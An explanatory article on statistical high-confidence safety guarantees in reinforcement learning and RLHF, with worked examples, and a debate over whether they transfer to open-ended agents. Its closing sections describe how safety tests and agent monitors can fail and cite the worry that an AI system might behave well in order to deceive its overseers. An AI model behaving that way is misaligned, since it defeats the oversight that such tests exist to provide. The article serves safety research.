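# Why statistical safety guarantees in reinforcement learning do not transfer to open-ended advanced AI

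## How a high-confidence safety test works and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from the consequences of its actions. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy. The program learns by replacing its policy with one that looks better on the data so far, but the new policy may do worse in use. A worse policy can lose money if the program picks advertisements, or put a patient in a coma if it sets insulin doses.

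Some learning algorithms come with a statistical guarantee against harm, called a high-confidence guarantee. The user defines harm, sets a limit on it, and chooses a tolerable probability of failure. A proof then shows that the algorithm's probability of returning a policy that exceeds the limit is no higher than the user chose. Researchers disagree about whether such guarantees can extend to general agents, meaning AI systems that take on open-ended tasks in the world rather than one task fixed in advance. Most of the disagreement is about the proof's assumptions, which are easiest to see by working through the proof.

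### The constraint

The usual statement of the method comes from Thomas, da Silva and colleagues in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019). They called such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who forecasts the future in probabilities.

A history, H, is the record of one run of decisions: the situations the program met, the actions it took and what came of them. The data, D, are a collection of histories. The algorithm, a, takes in data and puts out a policy, so a(D) is whatever policy emerges when the algorithm runs on D. The harm measure g gives every policy a number, and a policy counts as safe when that number is zero or less. The user chooses g, and also chooses δ, the failure probability. The algorithm must then satisfy

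Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose the user will accept harm in at most 5% of histories. Then g(π) is the true harm rate of policy π minus 0.05. The line above limits the probability that the algorithm returns a policy with a harm rate above 5% to at most δ.

The limit δ applies to the chance that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy, not the chance that something goes wrong on a given day of use. The only random thing in the constraint is the data set D. Thomas and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment in which someone collects a large number of complete data sets and runs the algorithm afresh on each. At most roughly 100δ% of the resulting policies will be unsafe. Any one policy either satisfies g ≤ 0 or does not, with no probability involved. Events in deployment enter the constraint only through g. In their example of a network that classifies tumours, the user might call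 the network safe if it misses a malignant tumour at most 0.1% of the time. That 0.1% is a rate among patients and is separate from δ.

A policy that meets a 5% harm limit can cause harm in one history out of twenty for as long as it runs and still count as safe under the definition. In the unlucky fraction δ of cases, the constraint does not limit how bad the policy can be.

The test guarantees safety only with high probability, not certainty. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of the same work, explains that nobody can in general guarantee that a learning algorithm will never produce undesirable behaviour. *AI Safety*, a plain-language overview from UMass, the first author's university, adds that an algorithm held to certainty could never act.

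### The algorithm

The basic algorithm has four steps.

1. Split the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂. In the regression algorithm of the *Science* article, D₁ gets 20% of the data and D₂ gets 80%.
2. Use D₁ alone to pick one candidate policy, c. A sensible choice is the policy with the best predicted performance among those likely to pass the next step.
3. Use D₂ alone to compute an upper bound U on g(c), by a method that gives a true upper bound with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the safety test.
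4. If U ≤ 0, return c. Otherwise return No Solution Found, and leave the existing policy in place.

All of the safety comes from the third and fourth steps. The designer can use any method, crude or sophisticated, to choose a candidate in the second step, and a poor choice only wastes a run. The test also doesn't require knowing why a policy behaves as it does.

The split is essential because testing several policies on the same data raises the chance that an unsafe one passes. Suppose a search covers two policies, both unsafe, and tests each on the same data. Each test wrongly passes its policy with probability up to δ, so the chance that at least one passes can reach 2δ. With a large set of possible policies, the failure probability can climb to 1, because a search for the policy that looks safest on a data set tends to find one that looks safer on that data than it is. Testing a single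 candidate once, on data not used to choose it, removes this problem. Jiang and Li (2016) state the same requirement for the estimates used in such tests in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, where the policy under evaluation must not depend on the samples used to evaluate it.

The designer adds No Solution Found to the list of permitted outputs and stipulates that its g is zero or less, so an algorithm can satisfy the constraint with any amount of data. An algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would satisfy the constraint but be useless, so in practice the better algorithm is the one that needs less data before it returns something else.

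### The proof

The argument is short. Take any fixed policy π. The bound in the third step has the property

Pr(g(π) ≤ U(π, D₂)) ≥ 1 − δ.

The candidate c depends on D₁, but D₁ and D₂ are independent. Given D₁, c is therefore a fixed policy and the distribution of D₂ is unchanged, so the inequality holds with c in place of π, whatever D₁ contains.

Because No Solution Found counts as safe, the algorithm can return an unsafe policy only by returning c when g(c) > 0. It returns c only when U, the upper bound on g(c), is at most 0. An unsafe result therefore requires g(c) > U, meaning the upper bound failed, which happens with probability at most δ. Hence Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

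The proof limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe policy across all runs, including those that return no policy, but it does not limit the share of unsafe policies among those returned. If every policy the search can reach is slightly unsafe, the algorithm will nearly always output No Solution Found, but any policy it does return will be unsafe.

The proof also covers only one run. Each time someone retrains on new data and tests again, there is another chance of up to δ of returning an unsafe policy, so over k runs the chance of at least one may be as high as kδ. With δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 after twenty runs and no longer guarantees anything. The paper that introduced the method gave the bound as 2δ however many times the algorithm ran, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. The *Science* supplement suggests that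 confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often one looks at the data, might keep the total at δ, but it leaves that as future work.

### A worked example

The bound that the *Science* article uses for its exact guarantees is Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963 about averages of independent quantities with a known range. If m test results each lie in an interval of width b, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true mean is no more than

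(observed mean) + b √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

The second term is a safety margin. It shrinks only with the square root of m, so halving it takes four times as much data.

Let each test history score 1 if harm occurred and 0 if not, so b = 1. The limit is 5% and δ is 0.05, which makes ln(1/δ) about 3.0. Suppose the candidate caused harm in 10 of 1,000 test histories. The margin is √(3.0/2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points, and the upper bound is 1% + 3.9% = 4.9%. That is under the 5% limit, so the algorithm returns the candidate.

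With 500 histories and 5 harms, the observed rate is again 1%, but the margin is now √(3.0/1,000), or about 5.5 points. The upper bound is therefore about 6.5%, and the test returns No Solution Found even though the candidate is the same. No candidate could pass with 500 histories, even with no observed harms, because the margin alone exceeds the limit.

This test is very cautious. At 1,000 histories a candidate passes with 11 harms or fewer, and a policy with a true harm rate just over 5% would pass less than once in a billion draws, far below the permitted one in twenty. Hoeffding's inequality needs more data because it has to hold for every distribution on the interval. When harms are scored 0 or 1, an exact binomial calculation puts the upper bound for 5 harms in 500 at about 2.1%, so the candidate that failed under Hoeffding's inequality would pass. Very rare harms still require a large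 sample under any bound.

Most published applications instead replace Hoeffding's inequality with Student's t-test, the standard textbook method, which treats the average as normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call the result quasi-Seldonian because the failure probability is then only approximately δ. On a synthetic hiring problem, their Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 data points to return a solution more often than not, while the t-test version needed around 10,000. But if the test data contain no harm at all, the sample variance is zero, and the t-test gives an upper bound of exactly zero however few histories there were. This is an unfortunate property in a safety test and a reason to check which bound a published guarantee uses.

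### The reinforcement learning version

The reinforcement learning case is older than the general framework. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calls an algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy with performance below a chosen floor is at most δ. One of the paper's applications is web advertising, where a company already has a working policy for choosing advertisements and would lose clicks if it switched to a worse one. The paper already includes the split into a small training set and a larger test set, the single safety test and No Solution Found, but the only harm it considers is poor performance. The general framework later let the user define harm separately from performance, and extended the idea to classification and regression.

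In the worked example, the test histories came from the candidate itself. But running an untested insulin policy on a patient to find out whether it is safe could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. In reinforcement learning, the available histories therefore come from the initial policy, π₀, and the test has to use them to estimate how well the candidate, π, would have done.

Importance weighting answers it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, a companion paper, set out the version that the safety test uses. Take a history in which the program met situations s₁, s₂, … and took actions u₁, u₂, …. Its probability under π is a product of two sorts of factor: the chance that π picks each action, and the chance that the environment then produces the next situation. Its probability under π₀ is the same product with π₀'s choices in place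 of π's. Divide one by the other and the environment's factors cancel, which leaves

w(H) = [π(u₁|s₁) / π₀(u₁|s₁)] × [π(u₂|s₂) / π₀(u₂|s₂)] × …

This weight depends only on the two policies' action probabilities, which we can compute because both policies are programs, so we don't need a model of the patient. If we multiply each old history's score by its weight and average the results, the expected value of that average is the score π would get.

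A one-step example shows that reweighting the old data gives the correct expected harm rate for a new policy. The initial policy picks treatment A 80% of the time and treatment B 20%. The new policy picks each half the time. A causes harm in 2% of cases and B in 10%, though nobody knows these rates, so the new policy's true harm rate is 6%. In the old data, each A case gets weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each B case gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The expected weighted harm is 0.8 × 0.625 × 2% plus 0.2 × 2.5 × 10%, which is 1% + 5% = 6%.

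The harm measure changes too. Thomas and colleagues use

g(π) = E[r′(H) | π₀] − E[r′(H) | π],

where E is the expected value and r′ is a score that falls as a history gets worse. In the simplest case r′ is −1 if the history contains harm and 0 if it does not, and g is then the new policy's harm rate minus the old one's. In the example just given that is 6% − 3.6% = 2.4%, above zero, so the new policy is unsafe. The limit of 5% has gone. The test now asks whether the new policy does more harm than the one already in place. As the UMass overview stresses, the user has only to recognise a bad outcome in a log, and need not know which settings of the program would cause one.

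Weighted scores can be hard to bound because a history that π₀ would rarely produce and π often would gets an enormous weight, and the weights can grow with every step of the task. The range b therefore matters as well as the number of histories. In the standard mountain car test problem, with 100,000 histories and an average weighted score of 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1, Thomas and colleagues found that Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound on performance of about minus 5.8 million. They derived a new inequality that cuts off the largest values before averaging, which gave a lower bound of 0.154.

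### Two experiments

The main demonstration in the *Science* article uses a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy is a bolus calculator, a formula for how much insulin to inject before a meal. One of its two adjustable numbers converts carbohydrates into an insulin dose, and the other corrects for blood sugar that is already too high or too low. Each history is one day with three meals of random size at random times. A hypothetical physician supplies a range for each number, and the initial policy draws a new pair from those ranges every day. The ranges include near-optimal settings and some that cause frequent hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar.

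Thomas and colleagues gave the algorithm 27 candidates, each a smaller box inside the physician's range. They set δ at 0.05 and defined harm as the prevalence of low blood sugar, so a candidate was unsafe if it raised that prevalence above the initial policy's. They used the quasi-Seldonian variant with the t-test. Because the candidates were few and fixed in advance, the algorithm could test each one on all the data instead of splitting it, and divide δ among the tests so that the allowed failure probabilities added up to δ. It returned the passing candidate with the best predicted performance. A comparison algorithm worked the same way without the safety test, though its objective still penalised low blood sugar.

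Across 200 trials, the algorithm with the test never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar. It sometimes found an improvement with one month of data and always did with five; the 2017 preprint had reported three to six months. The comparison algorithm often increased low blood sugar when data were scarce. By about 75 days, its policies were safe roughly 95% of the time, and the algorithm with the test began to return solutions regularly at around the same point. The test was therefore useful mainly in the early weeks, when it often kept the algorithm from returning a new policy.

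Zero failures in 200 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, which is well below δ. The failure rate also stayed well below 5% in a repeat of the experiment on all ten simulated adults, with 32 trials for each definition of harm. These are good results, since the t-test could have gone wrong. They are weaker evidence about real patients, because the simulator uses the same metabolism every day and leaves out exercise, which strongly affects blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues do not offer the policies for clinical use.

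The algorithm that limited low blood sugar often increased the time spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint g did not forbid. When the experimenters changed g to forbid this increase, the algorithm returned No Solution Found on every trial. They checked that this was correct and found that each of the 27 candidates either broke the new constraint or lowered performance.

The second experiment used real records from 43,303 students in Brazil to predict grades in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. Harm meant a difference between the average prediction errors for men and for women. On average, three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale. The quasi-Seldonian versions, with a permitted gap of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, had gaps between 0.01 and 0.03 and were slightly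 less accurate overall.

### Where the four assumptions enter

The first assumption is that the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each history is drawn separately from the same distribution. The proof first uses this assumption in the line Pr(g(π) ≤ U(π, D₂)) ≥ 1 − δ. Independence lets the margin shrink with √m. If 1,000 test histories are really 100 distinct ones repeated ten times each, the correct margin in the worked example is 12 points, not 3.9, and the computed bound is wrong. Identical distribution ensures that the test average estimates g rather than a blend of different conditions. Hoeffding's inequality requires independence but not identical distributions. Thomas and colleagues use this to combine histories from several earlier policies, since they all have the same expected value after weighting. The proof uses independence again when it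 substitutes c for π, because D₁ must carry no information about D₂ beyond what follows from their shared source.

The next assumption is that the environment is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same distribution of results. The reinforcement learning version of the test relies on this when it cancels the environment's factors in w(H). The factors cancel only if they are the same in the numerator and denominator, and they are not the same if the patient's metabolism has changed since the data were collected. The use of g also relies on stationarity, because the expected values in g refer to the conditions that produced the data, while the user cares about future conditions. If those conditions differ, the theorem is still true of the old ones, which makes the failure harder to notice. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that past data can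 support claims about the future only if the future resembles the past, and that the guarantees are approximate where the formal model does not fit exactly. The *Science* supplement lists as an open question whether other inequalities could tolerate a slight shift in the data.

The derivation relies on the existing policy, π₀, as a trusted baseline in three places. First, π₀ determines the first term of g(π) = E[r′(H) | π₀] − E[r′(H) | π], so a new policy passes if it is no worse than π₀. If π₀ is dangerous, its certified replacement may be too. Second, π₀ is in the denominator of w(H), so it must sometimes take every action that the new policy might take. The data hold no evidence about actions that π₀ never takes. This was acceptable in the 2015 papers because they scored performance from zero upwards, so missing evidence made a policy look worse than it was, but when harm is scored from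 zero upwards, missing evidence makes a policy look safer than it is. Third, the derivation stipulates that No Solution Found has g ≤ 0, which is reasonable when a doctor's current prescription simply stays in force. Thomas and colleagues concede that some applications require a decision other than No Solution Found, and that their formulation may then not be viable.

The constraint assumes from the start that harm can be measured, because it requires a function, g, that sorts every possible policy into safe and unsafe. The safety test also needs a score for individual histories whose average converges on g and whose range the user can bound. In the insulin experiment, a glucose meter supplies this score. The proof guarantees safety only as the user's g defines it, as the rise in high blood sugar showed, and the *Science* article says at the outset that the framework does not address undesirable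 behaviour that the user never considered.

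## The case that the guarantee carries over to general models

The proof in the previous section holds for any kind of policy, provided that each history has a harm score, the histories are drawn independently from one distribution, and the candidate is chosen without looking at the test data. Both a bolus calculator with two adjustable numbers and a language model with billions of parameters can meet those conditions. From the start, Thomas and colleagues presented the framework as applying to machines ranging from simple data analysis tools to systems with superhuman performance. Their group's web page, UMass' *AI Safety Research*, states the aim of making "Current and Future Intelligent Machines" well-behaved.

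### Why the size of the model does not matter

The safety margin in Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the number of parameters. Many other bounds in learning theory do, because they must hold at once for every model that training could have produced, and a larger number of parameters allows more possible models. The safety test only has to cover a single candidate. With 4,000 test histories and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 1.7% of the range of the scores for a model of any size.

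The guarantee also doesn't require anyone to know the distribution of the data. A company can sample the questions people ask a chatbot, even though no one could write down their distribution. Thomas and colleagues contrast this with older methods that require knowing the distribution in advance to build safety limits into the set of permitted solutions.

The test also treats the model as a black box, so it needs only the model's outputs and doesn't depend on finding the cause of bad behaviour. That cause can be hard to spot even in a simple model. In a synthetic hiring problem, Thomas and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés, and repeated this on 10,000 data sets of 1,000 applicants each. On average the predictions favoured one group over the other by 0.67 points, where aptitudes mostly lay between −3 and 3. None of the usual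 causes explained the gap, since the groups were equal in size, the records were accurate, a straight line was the best possible predictor, and unlimited data would have left the gap at 0.67. The gap came from minimising squared error, which made predictions too high for people with low aptitude and too low for people with high aptitude. If the cause is this easy to miss in a model with two parameters, a method that depends on finding it has little chance in a model with billions.

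*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, applies the same reasoning to certification before deployment. It compares a statistical certificate to the acceptance tests that aircraft and medical software must pass, and its method needs no access to the model's internals. The certificate is valid only for a stated range of inputs, and a separate monitor has to flag anything outside that range.

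The method also requires little of its users. Thomas told Stanford News (2019) that the aim was to make it easier for people who build AI into products to describe the outcomes it should avoid. With a general model, users still only need to recognise harm. A reader can tell that a chatbot has given instructions for making a weapon without knowing anything about the model's parameters.

Finally, if a general model is so unpredictable that the available data cannot show it to be safe, the algorithm returns No Solution Found. On this view, a broader task makes the safety test harder to pass, but a pass is as trustworthy as it would be for a narrow task.

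Developers can test language models without the importance weighting that the insulin problem required. They can run an untested model on stored prompts and score its responses before any user sees them. They therefore have no enormous weights to bound, and the existing policy need not have tried the same actions.

### The predecessor: Safe RLHF

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In the safety test's terms, the prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and one prompt with one response is a complete history.

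A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. A more complete answer to a question about how to become a serial killer is both more helpful and more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately on the two criteria. The workers also labelled each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. Agreement between workers was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

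Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model scores how harmful a response is, and the labels train it to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. Ideally, every response to every prompt would have a cost of zero or less. The researchers started from that constraint but found it hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Their training procedure puts more weight on cost when the average is over the limit and less when it is under.

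Three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, reduced the share of harmful responses to the evaluation prompts from 53% to 2.5%, as judged by crowdworkers. Each conversation was one prompt and one response. Despite the large reduction, Safe RLHF gives no probability that a finished model meets its constraint.

### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a held-out safety test to this procedure. Thomas is one of the authors. They call the method HC-RLHF, and its harm measure is

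g(π) = E[C(x, y)] − τ,

where x is a prompt, y is the response of the language model π, C(x, y) is the cost model's score, and τ is the highest average cost the user will accept. This is an absolute limit, whereas the insulin experiment compared the new policy with the old one. The existing model matters here only as something to fall back on after No Solution Found.

After the usual split of the data, the algorithm trains the candidate to earn the highest reward it can while satisfying a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

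(mean cost) + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ.

The pessimism offsets the bias from repeatedly checking the constraint on the same prompts. K combines 4 times the t-test margin for one training batch with 2 times the margin for the whole test set. At the batch sizes that Chittepu and colleagues report, the candidate has to clear the limit by at least about half a standard deviation.

The candidate then answers m prompts from the test set, and the cost model scores the answers. The safety test computes

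U = (mean cost) + t × (standard deviation of cost) / √m,

where t comes from Student's distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1. With the 4,000 test prompts in the main experiments, the margin is only about 2% of a standard deviation. The candidate passes if U ≤ τ. (The published pseudocode compares U with zero, which is correct only when τ = 0. For any other limit, τ has to come off the scores first.)

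Theorem 4.2 in the paper is the general guarantee applied to this g, and its proof follows the same steps. Under Assumption 4.1, the cost scores are i.i.d. and normally distributed, so their average is also normally distributed. Real cost scores need not be normal, but Chittepu and colleagues appeal to the central limit theorem, by which the average of a large sample is approximately normal. With 4,000 prompts, this is reasonable unless a handful of responses account for most of the cost.

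The approximation is poor when harm is rare and scored yes or no, so *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies reinforcement learning policies as black boxes, uses the exact binomial calculation instead. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative to the t-test, but it requires cost scores with a known range, which their way of training the cost model does not provide.

### The experiments

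The experiments used three open models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. These are small by current standards.

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Each run used 1,000 training examples resampled from a common pool. They measured each resulting model's average cost on a large separate set of prompts and found no unsafe models.

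Thirty trials without a failure put the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate at about 9.5%, just under the 10% the theorem allows. An algorithm that failed exactly 10% of the time would still produce 30 such trials about 4% of the time. These figures also assume that the trials are independent, but resampling from one pool makes them less independent. More importantly, every candidate passed the safety test, so the test never had to stop an unsafe model and the results would have been identical without it. The results are evidence that pessimistic training produces models with a low average cost, but they provide little evidence of how well the test catches unsafe ones.

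A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2-3B, using 72,000 training examples and limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Both methods produced safe models at the first three limits, but only HC-RLHF did at −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues ran one trial at each limit, which they acknowledge is too few to estimate Safe RLHF's failure rate. They argue that a user of Safe RLHF cannot know beforehand which limits the method will meet.

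Another language model, GPT-4o mini, also compared the two methods' responses. The overall comparison used prompts from eight safety categories, and the other two comparisons used 100 unseen test prompts.

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, overall | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
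| Qwen2.5-3B, overall | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The comparison is useful because the judge is separate from the reward and cost models used in training. The lead in helpfulness is fairly clear, but the lead in harmlessness is less so. If the two Llama models were equally harmless, a gap as large as 46 to 29 would still appear about one time in fifteen. At least the stricter constraint did not make the models less helpful, which is a common worry about safety training.

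### What the test certified

The theorem covers the average score that a learned cost model gives to single responses, on prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm does not return a model whose average is above τ.

Right after the proof, Chittepu and colleagues write that the guarantees "assume a stationary prompt distribution between training and deployment." They add that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, and that users may reword requests to evade detection. They leave these changes to future work.

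The cost model also makes errors. Even in Safe RLHF, which trained it on safety labels, it agreed with the human label on only about 86% of test responses. HC-RLHF drops those labels and trains the cost model on rankings alone. A ranking depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave all the predicted rankings unchanged. This training therefore doesn't tie a score of zero to the boundary between harmful and harmless, and the limit τ = 0 in the 30 trials has no fixed meaning in human terms. Restoring the labels would largely fix this without changing the theorem.

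An average can also hide serious harm. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50, the average is −0.49, so the model meets the definition of safe. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this "safety compensation" and penalise violations on each prompt separately.

Defenders of the framework can reasonably reply that the user chooses g. Suppose each response scores 1 if a human judge finds it harmful and 0 if not. The test then bounds the rate of harmful responses, and very safe answers can no longer offset a dangerous one. If none of 4,000 test responses were harmful, an exact binomial bound at δ = 0.1 would put the true rate below about 1 in 1,700, for a model of any size. Each test would require 4,000 human judgements.

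Researchers have also made progress on the learned score. In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) use a set of human preferences to bound the probability of returning a policy worse than the initial one under the unobserved true reward function. They tested their method, HC-RLHF, in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated control tasks, not on language models. The *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists other extensions, including algorithms for environments that change over time, populations with different demographics and corrupted training data. Holders of this view can fairly say that researchers are replacing the method's assumptions one by one, though HC-RLHF itself still assumes a stationary setting.

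### Larger models and agents

Two follow-up papers from 2026 share authors with HC-RLHF, but neither carries its guarantee to larger models. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem with averages by training a model so that its whole distribution of costs, including the worst cases, shifts downwards relative to a reference model. This is a training objective, with no pass-or-fail test at the end. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model frozen and uses a small set of prompts to decide how heavily to penalise cost when choosing among its responses. Avoiding retraining should make the method easier to apply to a large model, but the paper describes the result as a soft constraint on average cost.

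Other researchers have applied similar statistics to more capable systems. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies the instructions given to a language model that screens for attacks and leaks of sensitive information. The method selects instructions whose error rate is below a chosen limit with probability at least 1 − δ, given an i.i.d. sample of cases. Because it changes only the instructions, it could work with a model of any size. The certificate covers the screening, not everything the screened system might do.

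*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds on the probability that a state-of-the-art model gives a harmful response to a given prompt. Its main advance is in lower bounds, which can prove that this probability is at least a certain value. A safety certificate needs an upper bound that covers more than one prompt.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) deals with tool calls, the structured commands a language model agent uses to send an email or make a payment. A wrong recipient can do far more damage than a wrong subject line, but an error rate averaged over the whole command can hide wrong recipients, so the paper gives each type of field its own error limit. With n test examples of a type, the lowest limit the method can certify is 1/(n + 1), so certifying a 1% limit on wrong recipients requires at least 99 examples.

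*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) comes closer to open-ended work. It bounds the probability that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts, which matters when the task is dangerous. The bounds depend on assumptions about how the steps relate and whether test results carry over to deployment. The paper warns that audits do not test these assumptions, and that changing them can substantially change the number of attempts a certificate covers.

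## The case that it does not carry over

Sceptics accept the theorem but object to its use on general agents. Their argument has three premises.

1. The guarantee is conditional. It holds only if the data are i.i.d., the environment is stationary, the baseline policy is safe and the user can measure harm.
2. A general agent in deployment breaks at least one of these conditions.
3. When a condition fails, the proof no longer limits the chance that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy.

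If all of this is true, we cannot reliably infer anything about a general agent's deployment from δ. An agent could violate every condition and never hurt anyone, but passing a safety test would not be a reason to expect it to be harmless.

Nobody disputes that the guarantee is conditional. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the general pattern as a formula, which in words is

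(abstract guarantee) and (assumptions) ⇒ (operational guarantee).

An abstract guarantee is a property proved for a model and its design data. An operational guarantee is a claim about the real system in its real surroundings, which events could refute. If the proof's assumptions fail for the real system, the abstract guarantee is still true, but it implies nothing about that system. The risk might be lower than δ, slightly higher, or close to 1.

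Most of the dispute is therefore about whether general agents break the conditions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that sufficiently general agents inevitably meet novel situations in the real world. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that agents change their surroundings by acting, that the software tools they call change over time, and that agents that seem safe alone may be unsafe together. According to *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025), if the relationships in the data change over time, ordinary statistical AI is reliable only while conditions match those of its training.

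Researchers who issue certificates also say that the certificates hold only under narrow conditions. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies language models that judge the output of other models. Each certificate covers one model being judged, with one set of sampling settings, one set of standing instructions and one distribution of prompts. The prompts may include attacks, but if their distribution changes, the certificate has to be recomputed.

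### Three ways a guarantee can fail

| The guarantee is | Meaning | Example | Broken assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | The true chance of returning an unsafe policy exceeds δ | An agent passes its test on ordinary customers, then fraudsters flood in | The data are not i.i.d., or the environment is not stationary |
| Beside the point | The bound is true of a quantity nobody cares about | A test shows that a chatbot is polite, when users feared it would leak their medical records | The user cannot state or measure the harm, or the baseline policy is itself dangerous |
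| Unobtainable | The test always returns No Solution Found | A laboratory demands less than one disaster in a million tasks but can test only 10,000 | Nobody can score enough histories, or the baseline policy rarely tries the new policy's actions |

When conditions change after testing, the guarantee can fail far more often than δ allows. Suppose an agent that handles refunds causes harm in 1% of ordinary cases and 30% of cases that involve a fraudster. Fraudsters make up 2% of the test histories, so the harm rate in testing is about 1.6%. With a limit of 5% and 10,000 test histories, this policy will pass almost every time. If fraudsters then learn of the agent and become 20% of its cases, the harm rate rises to 6.8%. Nearly every run that finds such a policy will now return one that is unsafe in deployment, even though δ was 0.05. More test data of the same kind would make the policy even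 more likely to pass. The bound still holds for the test conditions, but it does not hold for deployment, which is what the user wanted it to cover.

A guarantee does not protect against harms that the harm measure g leaves out. Thomas and colleagues exclude harms the user never considered, and their first g for insulin missed high blood sugar, even though insulin can hurt a patient in only a few well-known ways. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an agent with email, a bank account and a programming environment might do harm.

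The guarantee can fail in two ways when the baseline policy is dangerous. Passing the safety test may show only that the new policy is no worse than the baseline, which doesn't make it safe. If the algorithm instead returns No Solution Found, that result counts as safe but leaves the dangerous policy in place, so the guarantee is false.

A false guarantee is harder to notice than an unobtainable one. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a monitor that screens the actions of tool-using agents. The monitor's certificate requires labelled examples of forbidden actions. If a user with n examples wants the chance of missing a violation to be below about 1/(n + 1), the monitor blocks everything, so the user can see that no useful guarantee is available. The certificate can also be false, because conditions may drift in the middle of a task. The user would get no warning, since they would see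 a passed test whether or not the guarantee was sound.

### From safe tests to dangerous use

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the most far-reaching version of the argument in 2022. He was writing about training, but the argument applies equally to safety tests. Developers cannot let a system attempt something lethal to find out whether it will. They have to train and test it where they would survive its failures, so it must either be too weak to do great damage or lack the opportunity. A system powerful enough to be very useful will later have such opportunities, so its good behaviour must carry over from those conditions to ones in which it could do great harm.

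Yudkowsky expects statistical safety guarantees to fail for advanced AI. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacked, and some problems may first appear then, such as behaving well to deceive its overseers. He would settle for a better than even chance that a powerful system does not kill a billion people.

This change is harder to correct for than the one in the refund example. The refund test data included some fraudsters, so anyone who knew the new proportions could reweight the histories and get the right harm rate. In Yudkowsky's case, reweighting cannot give the right rate because the test data contain no dangerous opportunities.

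In the 2025 essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and treats it as the central difficulty in giving AI systems safe motives. Carlsmith adds that safe tests become scarcer as systems improve. For example, a system that is very good at hacking has dangerous options on any computer with ordinary security.

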